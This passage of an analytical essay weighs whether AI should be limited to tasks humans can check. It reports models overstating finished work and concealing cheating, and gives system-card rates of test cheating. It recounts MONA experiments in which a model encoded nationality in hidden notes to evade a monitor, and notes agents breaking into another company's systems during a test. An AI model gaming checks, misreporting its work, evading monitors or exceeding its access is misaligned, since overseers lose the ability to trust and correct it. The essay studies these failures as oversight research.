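The models in this experiment were tiny and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Someone with enough time could also have checked the tasks. In the reading task, the researchers knew the right answers because several people had worked them out without a time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the judge is hurried, but not what happens when no judge is good enough. It also reveals a weakness in Krueger's wording, which would allow behaviours that people *feel* they can competently judge. After training, the evaluators in the reading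 task were more often completely confident in a wrong answer. A workable limit would need to be based on how often people accept bad work rather than how sure they feel.

### Newer models on harder work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described similar behaviour in much more capable models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. His account is based mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and on other people's impressions, not on a controlled study. He often gives the models long, difficult projects with little supervision, and he expects people who work closely with them on ordinary programming to see far fewer problems.

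Greenblatt found that the models often overstated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

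In another project, several copies of a model worked separately to improve a score, and one of them cheated. Greenblatt asked a model to combine their methods and explain the differences. The model described the cheating method without drawing attention to the cheating, and he wasted time refining the combined version. Again, the model identified the problem as soon as he asked.

These faults were most common on work that was difficult or hard to test automatically. Greenblatt thinks developers grade such work poorly in training, so models learn to seem successful. He suspects the models picked up a jumble of habits that happened to earn good grades, and does not think they are pursuing a hidden plan. But work that is hard to check is often also hard to do, so a model that merely lacked the ability would do worse on it too. Greenblatt acknowledges that he often cannot tell the two explanations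 apart. The models quickly admitted the faults when asked directly, which suggests they could recognise them, although the question may also have prompted them to look again.

He can also report only the faults he eventually found. Using other copies of the models as reviewers helped, but the reviewers sometimes accepted the first model's account of its work even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He estimates that instructions and review procedures tailored to his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

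Developers have run more systematic tests of one form of cheating. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks with tests that a model can pass only by cheating. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe its testing of each new model. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a reader's account of one card, reproduces the figures below.

| Model | Cheated with no special instruction | Cheated when told not to |
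|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, so each model may have made only 40 attempts. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by just three attempts, and the left-hand column shows no clear trend. The fall to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is larger and suggests that developers can make models follow an instruction not to cheat. But on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), according to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview.

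Bowkis and colleagues cite a related figure from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. The model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. That test counted false reports, while Anthropic's counted attempts to cheat, so the two figures cannot be used to judge which company's models are more honest.

These percentages come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't measure how often AI cheats in everyday work, where most tasks have one. The testers knew honest success was impossible, so they could recognise a fake. This matters for the task limit because the directors of the company with the AI chief executive would not know whether a problem had a solution, and could mistake a fake for an achievement.

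### Whether better models will outgrow these faults

Many of these faults may be temporary. A model that leaves a project half finished annoys paying customers, so developers have good reason to fix it. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the behaviour he described had about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance of almost disappearing. His estimates applied to tasks as demanding for the models of 2027 as his own were for the models he was using, not to the same tasks.

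By contrast, he thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automatic tests are useless, and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work. He expects companies to fix the faults that are easy to notice and measure, because they can train against those. He calls the future he considers most likely around the time AI takes over AI research "Slopolis". In it, highly capable systems still produce poor work that looks good wherever people struggle to check it.

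The evidence since April is mixed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported the best results to date on the company's automated audit of model behaviour. In the outputs it monitored from use inside the company, Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or evasion of oversight, and fewer than 0.01% involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service. But Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than the previous version, Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

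A model can become more accurate and also give more false answers if it declines fewer questions. Suppose an older model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. A newer one answers 72 correctly and 13 wrongly, and declines 15. The newer model gives more correct answers, but someone who cannot check them also receives more false ones.

The good audit results are only weak evidence against Greenblatt's prediction about tasks that are hard to check. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also led him to expect very well-behaved models, but his experience was different. He attributes this partly to his unusual projects and partly to the company improving the behaviour it measures. His one-year forecasts run until April 2027 and concern work that is easier to assess than the tasks in dispute. Developers can confirm that a model has stopped abandoning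 half-finished code more reliably than anyone can confirm that it has stopped giving persuasive but mistaken advice on questions that divide experts.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

People also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so the case for limiting AI to tasks people can check is stronger if AI makes this problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give five reasons to expect AI to do so in alignment research. They imagine AI agents producing much of the evidence that developers use to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe.

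One reason to keep AI to tasks people can check is that training for human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, but developers can correct an AI system far more times than anyone could correct a person over a career.

AI agents also make mistakes that would not occur to a person, such as giving a secret test a telltale file name. Some could be almost impossible for a person to notice. Language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test written by an AI agent might reveal its purpose to the model taking it even if a reviewer found nothing wrong.

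AI agents' mistakes may also be more closely related than those of separate research groups, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the next system is safe as if it is scheming, and that developers initially consider the two equally likely. If the results are independent, they raise the odds that the system is safe to 1,024 to 1. If all ten describe the same evidence in different ways, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance of scheming. Every paper could be accurate and the overall conclusion still badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

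The remaining two reasons are volume and difficulty. Agents may produce so much research that reviewers hurry and miss connections between papers, and some of the arguments needed to align very capable AI may use concepts that people cannot follow. Only difficulty is a reason to limit which tasks AI does, since developers can deal with excess volume without excluding any kind of task.

Bowkis and colleagues support these claims with arguments and examples, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss each kind of mistake. The list also makes the comparison with people look more one-sided than it is. Human scientists share training and fashions too, which is how nearly all of them came to believe in the aether.

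Physicists had decades to correct that belief. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually progresses through repeated attempts that expose earlier mistakes. Alignment researchers may not get repeated attempts. If developers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the error, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do catastrophic harm.

This supports the premise about irreversible harm well, but it covers only some uncheckable tasks. A company that rents a workshop on mistaken advice, for example, can give up the lease. The argument therefore supports a limit on uncheckable work with irreversible consequences much better than a limit on all uncheckable work. A defender of the wider limit could reply that small decisions accumulate. If an AI agent designs a flawed measure of safety, later agents may spend months improving their scores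 on it, and the flaw will affect every result that depends on the measure.

Neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Greenblatt concludes that people should keep AI away from tasks people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues want developers to find reliable ways to train AI for these tasks, and Greenblatt expects that people will have to hand them over once AI becomes capable enough.

### Approving each step in advance

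Developers could try to avoid mistaken approval by rewarding results instead. But an AI chief executive rewarded for profit would have an incentive to increase profits by means the directors would forbid. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this incentive, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method comes close to building a task limit into training, because a system learns long-term plans only when people expect them to work.

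Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare the range of plans that experts can understand to a spotlight. Scalable oversight is meant to widen the spotlight, while their method, MONA, is designed to keep the system inside it. They are mainly concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through two or more steps that only work together. Such a plan is hard to detect because each step may look harmless, and an early step can weaken the checks on a later one.

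Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step *i* that leads to the highest total of

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and the sum covers all the rewards from the next step to the last one, *T*. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future, and 𝔼 means the average over what might happen. An action can therefore score well only because of what it makes possible later. MONA replaces the sum with a single number:

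$$r_i + r_i^{A}$$

The added term is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose an AI chief executive chooses an auditor and later reports the company's profits. A strict auditor would make it report the true figure, which earns 5 points, while a lenient one would let it report an inflated figure, which earns 10. Ordinary training counts these later points towards the choice of auditor, so the system learns to choose the lenient one. Under MONA, the directors score the choice when the system makes it, and the later points do not count towards it. The directors value careful audits, so they give 3 points for the strict auditor and 1 for the lenient one. The system therefore learns to choose the strict auditor, even if the directors never suspected or imagined the fraud.

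Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, a MONA-trained system has no incentive to influence any situation or reward after the current step, whereas ordinary training creates an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA-trained system still has an incentive to mislead the person judging the current step into approving it.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings they had designed to make multi-step cheating possible. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With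 MONA, the model scored lower in training but wrote much better programs.

In another setting, the same type of model reviewed loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected how well the loan performed, and a monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to record nationality in a hidden code and use it in the final decision. The last setting was a simple grid world in which a program earned points for moving a block while monitored by a camera. Under ordinary training, the program learned to obstruct the camera's view and score twice. MONA prevented the cheating in both settings.

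Farquhar and colleagues also found that approval could work well even when the overseer's predictions were unreliable. But multi-step cheating could return if the overseer based approval on what happened after the action. The experiments with language models had only two steps, and the grid world was very simple, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it would perform in a job as varied as running a company.

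MONA's main drawback is that it excludes good plans that people do not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. If expert players had scored each move in advance, they would have discouraged it. Similarly, an AI chief executive trained with MONA would learn to close a profitable factory only if the directors expected the closure to help, so the company would lose the benefit of any good closure they wrongly doubted. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They do not recommend it for today's systems, because they think the potential harm from those systems is still too limited to justify the loss of performance.

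MONA also depends on people being able to judge each step. Wen and colleagues' reading task had only one step, in which the model gave an answer with an argument and the evaluator accepted or rejected it, so MONA would not have helped. It does not remove motives that a system acquired in some other way, such as from a personality its developers tried to give it. Combined with a task limit, MONA could stop a system from assembling a harmful plan out of steps that people can check one by one, but it would not make a step safe if people could not check it.

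### The value that would remain

The premise that checkable tasks would provide enough value has the least evidence. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* does not estimate how much would be lost by limiting AI to those tasks. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a system trained with MONA could still far exceed human ability, which is plausible because recognising a good plan is often easier than thinking of one. A company could use AI to forecast next month's demand, search contracts for errors and propose cheaper delivery routes, because its staff could check the results against sales figures, the contracts and fuel bills.

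The company could not use AI for decisions whose merits its staff could not assess at any stage. Many businesses may lose little by this, because human executives already make those decisions tolerably well. The loss would be much greater where people are doing badly without AI and could not recognise the answers they need.

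## Whether the most valuable tasks lie beyond human checking

Opponents of limiting AI to tasks people can check argue that the limit would rule out the work for which people most need help. They reason that if people knew how to stop ageing, secure the world's computers against hostile AI or make a highly capable AI system safe, they would presumably have done so already. Some of these problems may also be urgent. In his reply to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, Christiano wrote that if the world contains misaligned systems competent enough to run a company, people will probably need aligned AI doing complex work to help them survive.

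This argument is too quick, because people can check some work that they cannot do themselves. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Biologists measuring proteins one at a time had managed only a small fraction of that, but they can test any single prediction in a laboratory. By contrast, any consultant can write a ten-year strategy for a company, but nobody can tell when it is delivered whether it is good. A task limit would allow AI to predict protein shapes but not to write such strategies. How much value the limit would sacrifice therefore depends on whether people could recognise success at the tasks they value most.

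### Medicines, materials and mathematics

People can check a medicine without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. An AI system could likewise design a drug by reasoning that no chemist can follow, and doctors could still test it by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who don't.

The formula for the probability that an accepted output is good shows how much such trials can do. Suppose that one in ten of the drugs that reach human trials works, and that a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. A drug that passes one trial then has an 80% chance of working. If it passes two independent trials, as regulators have traditionally wanted, the chance is 99.3%. The 2.5% comes from luck in which patients receive the drug, so it stays the same however clever the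 drug's designer is, as long as the designer does not also run the trial. Human raters' error rate is not fixed in this way, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed.

Trials are less good at finding harm. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no cases. A trial of ordinary length will also miss any harm that takes twenty years to appear. Doctors reduce these risks by giving a new drug to a few people before they give it to many, and by withdrawing it if something goes wrong. This takes years, so an AI system that designed a thousand promising drugs in a week would not soon produce a thousand medicines. New materials are usually quicker to check. A laboratory can measure within days how much charge a new battery holds, though it needs longer to find out whether it will last fifteen years.

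These are also among the benefits AI companies promise most often. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that aligned AI will advance science, develop new therapies and bring about material abundance. People could recognise most of that if it happened.

Mathematicians can often check results faster still. Anthropic announced on its page for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s, so Claude's contribution was writing out the whole argument in Lean. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while still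 less general than people had assumed it would need to be. If he was right, people may get a good deal of superhuman work from systems that could not run a company.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts illustrate that a formal proof does not establish whether a result matters. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it gave the subject more attention, but that the company prioritizes automating AI research and alignment research.

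### Defence against other AI

Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. He expects that AI agents will be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and that some will pursue their own aims and bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them into helping. AI may also make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. He believes there is a narrow window for securing critical systems with the best available models.

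He wants defensive AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. People can check much of the work on infrastructure. If an AI system reports a security flaw in a hospital's software, an engineer can exploit the flaw, install the fix and try the same attack again. She cannot be sure that no other flaws remain, but each fix is useful on its own.

An AI attacker might cross a network in seconds, too fast for a person to approve each countermeasure. Defenders can learn how often their system responds well by rehearsing attacks beforehand and reading the logs afterward. But rehearsals cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, and a defensive system with the authority to disconnect a power station could do great damage by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents overstepped their limits during a security test by breaking into the systems of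 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds.

Some new protective measures are easier to check than others. Engineers could test an air filter by releasing a harmless microbe upwind of it. But they could not test a plan to deter a hostile AI from attacking, because a year without an attack might mean either that the plan worked or that no AI intended to attack.

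Defenders have a further disadvantage because attackers hardly need to check anything. A criminal can let an AI system attempt a thousand break-ins and accept 990 failures, but a hospital needs to know that its defences work. If only defenders stop to review the AI's work, they will be slower than attackers. This is a good reason to start early on the defensive work that people can check, and it may eventually be a reason to let AI act without approval.

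Pachocki argues for smarter models, whatever tasks people then give them. He does not claim that defensive work has to be uncheckable, and he warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness. His argument is therefore stronger against limiting how capable models are than against limiting which tasks they do, except where defence has to be faster than any reviewer.

### Alignment research

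Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued for automating alignment research in a talk at Anthropic in April 2025. He compares the capability of a developer's most capable system with the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. To stay out of danger, the developer has to raise the safe level quickly enough or hold capability back. If AI speeds up capability research while people do alignment research by hand, capability soon exceeds the safe level. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast. Advances that would have taken five years then arrive in six months, and alignment researchers who needed those five years finish four and a half years late.

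Carlsmith also considered how people might manage without automating the work. The problem could turn out to be easy, or powerful AI could take a long time to arrive. Governments could agree on a pause long enough for human researchers to finish, or for someone to develop computer simulations of human brains that could do the research quickly. He thought all of these options sounded rough and did not want to rely on luck.

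His target is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Many copies of such a system, working faster than people, could do far more research even if none of their ideas were beyond human reach. Much of the value would come from volume, and reviewers would be judging work closer to a colleague's than a superior's. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects AI to help in small ways, by proposing ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the difficulty of stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

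Much of this research is as checkable as other experimental science. A researcher forms a hypothesis about why a model lies, changes the training and counts the lies again. Carlsmith points out that AI researchers have advantages over biologists, since they can read and alter every part of the model and repeat an experiment quickly.

The decision that a new system is safe to release is much harder to check, because nobody wants to test it by letting the system fail. Carlsmith compares it to engineers' judgements about rockets and nuclear plants, where they understand the parts well enough to be confident about untested conditions. But engineers gained much of that understanding from accidents. Christiano is generally more optimistic than Yudkowsky about learning from experiments, but he concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced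 to solve it in time. He expects some of the most important questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

A small amount of uncheckable work can hold up everything else. Suppose people keep a share *u* of the research for themselves, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as they would. The research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{u + \dfrac{1-u}{s}}$$

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when AI accelerates only part of the research. Suppose a share *u* of the work still takes humans as long as before, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast. If *u* is 0.2 and *s* is 10, the research goes 3.6 times as fast, and if *u* is 0.5, it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise these figures above 5 and 2. Nobody has measured *u* for alignment research. A rule limiting AI to tasks humans can check might let it do four-fifths of the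 work and still leave alignment far behind capability research running at ten times its old speed.

Capability research also has slow steps that people carry out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that more than half of the successful tasks on which its agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If both kinds of research depend on human judgement, the gap between them is smaller. However, capability researchers can stop waiting for that judgement with less risk. If they trust a bad idea, a training run fails and they start again, whereas alignment researchers who trust a bad idea may release a dangerous system.

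### Running institutions and planning for the long term

Businesses can check more of an AI manager's work than the example of the AI chief executive suggests, because they make many decisions repeatedly. Suppose a chain has 400 shops whose yearly profits typically differ from the average by 20%. It picks 200 at random and lets an AI system set their prices. Luck alone would usually make the two groups differ by about two percentage points, so if the AI-priced shops beat the others by five points, that would be fairly good evidence that the system is better at pricing. The chain could judge this without understanding the prices, but it would still have to make sure that the system was not raising profits by cheating customers.

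The chain cannot make such a comparison for a decision it makes only once, such as whether to merge with a rival. A central bank cannot give half the country a different interest rate. Overseers can judge choices like these only by the slow and noisy results of a single case.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment* quotes an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it and make the decisions a parent would make. She has no trusted adult to advise her, and she can neither judge the candidates nor run the company herself. People deciding whether to appoint an AI chief executive are better off in one respect, because they already have human executives. They would therefore gain only the AI's improvement over those executives. The improvement could be large in countries with terrible governments, though such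 governments might be the least likely to appoint an honest adviser.

Advocates of AI chief executives have not estimated how much better such systems would run a company. One person who replied to Krueger said that safety researchers should aim to build them because someone else might do so anyway.

Advice about the distant future is the clearest example of work that people cannot check. If an AI system recommends how to divide power between nations over the next three centuries, everyone who receives the recommendation will die before the results are known. People can also observe only one history, and they disagree about what would count as a good outcome. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a poor record on questions that people can settle only by thinking and arguing, and cites philosophy, futurism and political debate. He suggests testing AI forecasters on small simulated civilisations, which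 researchers could run forward to check the forecasts. This would at least expose bad forecasters, though success in a simulation would be weak evidence of success in the real world.

Good advice on questions such as how to govern powerful technology could be more valuable than any medicine, because a mistake might last for centuries. But the distant future may depend so much on chance that a superhuman adviser would hardly do better than a thoughtful person, in which case the advice would be worth very little. Current evidence is far from settling which is true.

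### Yudkowsky's argument that people could not check what would save them

In *AGI Ruin*, the essay to which Christiano's 2022 post responds, Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim about the tasks on which survival depends. He argues that somebody will have to use AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His illustration is building microscopic machines that melt the specialised chips AI runs on. He claims that if an AI output is powerful enough for such an act, people cannot make it safe to use by checking it first.

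He argues that people would turn to AI because it had worked out things they did not know. If they could foresee all the effects of its plan, the system would have to be much weaker than people in that field. The plan would also act on a world that nobody fully understands. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. A system trying to deceive its overseers could also choose a plan that exploits their ignorance.

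Checking rarely requires anyone to foresee every effect. The person from the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for acts that people cannot test on a small scale. A laboratory could confirm that the microscopic machines melt a chip in a sealed box, but not what else they might do once they had spread around the world, and one hidden instruction would be enough to kill everyone.

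In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky challenged readers to name an act that only AI could devise but that people could verify. One reader suggested asking for design tools instead of designs. People would ask the AI for a program that simulates molecules, test its predictions against experiments piece by piece, and then design the machines themselves. Yudkowsky said he had needed to think about this for more than five seconds, which he called a huge victory. Another reader guessed that the complete plans might be ten to a hundred times as complicated as anything people had made before, and asked whether checking them would really be impossible.

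Yudkowsky had written that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Ngo asked how much time Yudkowsky would need to establish that such a textbook was safe to follow if it had been written in a year by an AI system just clever enough to write it. Yudkowsky answered that no amount would be enough.

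The discussion then turned to a textbook written by evil clones of Yudkowsky. He thought he might catch them steering him toward one particular bad design if they had worked on the book for 200 years, but he would have no chance if they had worked on it for 200,000. If they only wanted him to make some fatal mistake, he doubted he could ever be 90% confident in the book without spending as long on it as they had.

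According to these answers, the difficulty of checking depends heavily on the author's intentions. An honest author makes mistakes in random places and tries to point them out, so they are easier to find than mistakes a hostile author has put where the reader will not look. Yudkowsky's pessimism about checking therefore rests largely on his expectation that a system clever enough to help will also be hostile. Someone who expects AI to be sloppy but not hostile has much less reason to accept his conclusion.

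Christiano thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger without one decisive act, through many smaller contributions such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. He also rejects the claim that people could not check AI's contributions. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining abilities they learned on small tasks with quick feedback. People could check many parts of such a project, though parts that work separately can still fail when combined.

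Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, verifying work is "much, much easier" than producing it. When readers asked for examples, he said it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, to confirm a physics theory than to think of it, and to test a computer chip than to build it. He thought the same was true of philosophy and predictions about the future, but acknowledged that the evidence there was less objective.

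Several readers objected that none of this applies when someone is trying to deceive the reviewer. Christiano agreed that someone could probably design a chip that only seemed useful, but he thought that would be much harder than designing a useful one. He added that recognising a sound argument against the chip would also be much easier than creating the deception, though this helps only if somebody makes the argument. Another reader accepted that checking is much easier than doing, but not that it is generally easy enough. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger claim that checking is generally easy.

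In Christiano's best examples, people can check the result by running the chip or repeating the experiment. These examples are good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about AI research in general, but much weaker evidence about the decision to release a system that might be hiding something.

### Understanding with unlimited time

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no explanation is permanently beyond human reach. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". Any ordinary computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and he thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. A more advanced mind might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for that with notes, computers and patience. He compares believing that some things are inexplicable to us, even with unlimited help, to believing in the supernatural.

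If Deutsch is right, an AI system's overseers could eventually understand any true explanation for its decisions, but they have limited time before they must act. Suppose the full case for a decision has ten million steps, and a director can follow one step a minute. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, she would need about 83 years. A thousand people could divide the work and finish in a month, but none of them would understand the whole argument, and they might all miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

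Deutsch's argument also concerns explanations that people can study. An AI system may reach a good decision from millions of faint patterns without an explanation it could write down.

His view is more helpful to overseers who need only a few careful judgements. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests imagining researchers who can assess a handful of an AI system's outputs, slowly and at great expense, instead of researchers who can't understand the outputs at all. It compares this to finding prompts that get around a model's safety training, which researchers can do, but not quickly enough to test every change they make.

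Checking a few outputs gives only limited assurance about the rest. If researchers choose 20 outputs at random from 10,000, study each until they are certain about it and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all the outputs are bad. That might be good enough for marketing copy, but it is far from enough when a single bad output could be catastrophic.

### What present experience leaves out

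People can most easily see the value of AI where they can check its work, so present experience may understate its value on tasks they can't check. A company can count the hours AI saves on invoices, but if its directors reject a brilliant suggestion because they don't see the point of it, the benefit they missed won't be counted or reported in a survey.

Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than abilities that are hard to quantify. Today's systems may therefore be poor at strategy partly because nobody knows how to train them for it. People have also given them few chances to try. Fortune reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the research work that OpenAI's staff give to agents. Great success at programming and modest success at strategy is therefore what we would expect so far, even if superhuman strategy were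 eventually worth far more.

The same bias can make uncheckable work look better than it is. Once a company starts taking an AI system's strategic advice, its directors will hear fluent reasons for every recommendation and may credit the system with successes that were due to luck. Weak results in the past also don't show that superhuman strategy would be very valuable. Its value could be large or small, and people could gain it only by following advice they could not judge.

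### How much value falls on each side

| Task | What people could check | What would remain beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and materials | Nearly all of the benefit, often over years | Rare or long-delayed harm |
| Mathematics | Whether a formally stated theorem is true | Whether a new direction is worth pursuing |
| Defence | Repairs to software, physical protection, average performance in rehearsals | Single decisions made in seconds, responses to new kinds of attack |
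| Alignment research | Most experiments | Whether the evidence makes a new system safe to release |
| Running institutions | Decisions that they repeat many times | Large decisions that they make once |
| Advice on the long-term future | Facts, arithmetic and short-term forecasts | Almost everything that makes the advice valuable |

Humans can check most of the benefits that people commonly hope for from AI. Cures, cheaper energy, better materials, safer software and new theorems could transform ordinary life, and people could get them from systems whose reasoning nobody follows. On this evidence, it is wrong to claim that the most valuable work as a whole lies beyond human checking.

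Humans can check most of the valuable tasks, but the safety of those tasks may depend on the ones they cannot check. If developers wrongly decide that a very capable system is safe to release, the medicines it has already designed will do little to make up for the harm. The case against limiting AI to checkable tasks therefore rests mainly on a few decisions about alignment and defence, and on long-term advice whose value nobody can yet estimate.

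## How the answer depends on what the task is worth

People who want AI to do work that humans cannot check usually point to how valuable the work is. If an AI system could make the next generation of AI safe, or protect power stations from attack, they are willing to accept a fair chance of failure. That reasoning works only if the possible loss stays fixed as the value rises. A small decision model, with numbers invented for illustration, makes this dependence explicit.

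### A threshold for building

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build AI for a task that people cannot check. Good work is worth *U* and bad work costs *L*. The probability that the work is good is *p*. If the developer decides against building, people still have the checkable substitute (the best result they can get by using AI only on checkable tasks), which is worth *C*. Building pays *pU* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it beats the substitute only if

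$$p > \frac{C+L}{U+L}$$

Here *p* is the probability that an output is good once the overseer has accepted it. In the table, *C* is always 4.

| Value *U* | Threshold for *p* if *L* = 100 | Threshold for *p* if *L* = 10*U* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 20 | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| 50 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.913 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.909 |

When the loss is fixed, the more a task is worth, the less likely the work has to be good to justify building. A task worth 10 requires at least a 94.5% chance of good work, but a task worth 100 requires only 52%. New directions in mathematics are roughly like this. Nobody can tell at the start whether one is worth pursuing, but a bad one wastes only a few salaries, however valuable a good one would have been. A task limit that excluded such work would be hard to defend.

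In the right-hand column, the loss is ten times the value, and the threshold hardly changes as the value rises. It is 0.913 for a task worth 100 and cannot fall below 10/11, because each extra unit of value brings ten more units of possible loss. Running a company is closer to this case. An AI chief executive can do far more good than a system that sets prices in one shop, but its wider authority also lets it do far more harm. In general, if the loss is *k* times the value, the threshold cannot fall below *k*/(*k* + 1). This minimum is 0.5 when the loss equals the value and 0.999 when the loss is a thousand times the value.

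A higher value therefore favours building only if the possible loss does not grow with it. Developers can sometimes keep the loss from growing, for example by capping what the system may spend or starting with decisions that people can reverse. For a task worth 1,000, cutting the possible loss from 10,000 to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.909 to 0.095. Raising the task's value could not lower the threshold that far if the possible loss stayed ten times the value.

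The threshold also depends on the value of the substitute, *C*. If *U* and *L* are both 100, raising *C* from 4 to 90 raises the threshold from 0.52 to 0.95. People can check nearly all the benefit of a new medicine, so an uncheckable system would add little there and would have to be almost certain to work. The case for uncheckable work is stronger where the substitute is poor, as it may be for judging whether a very capable system is safe to release.

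### The value of waiting

Developers can also wait until the work is more likely to be good. Suppose *U* is 100, *L* is 1,000, and a delay would raise *p* from 0.90 to 0.95. Building now yields 90 − 100 = −10 on average, while building later yields 95 − 50 = 45. The delay is therefore worth up to 55 units to a developer who would otherwise build at once. A more careful developer would use the checkable substitute for now, because 0.90 is below the threshold of 0.913. The substitute yields 4, so the delay is worth 41 units to her.

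In general, raising *p* by some amount is worth that amount times (*U* + *L*). If the possible loss were only 100, the same delay would be worth 10 units. Waiting is worth more when failure would be worse, even if success would be no better.

Waiting can help by making the work better or by revealing whether it is good. Suppose *p* stays at 0.90 in the example, but the delay allows a perfect test. The developer builds in the nine cases out of ten where the work passes and uses the substitute in the tenth, for an average of 90.4. Real tests are much weaker, and for an uncheckable task they may hardly help.

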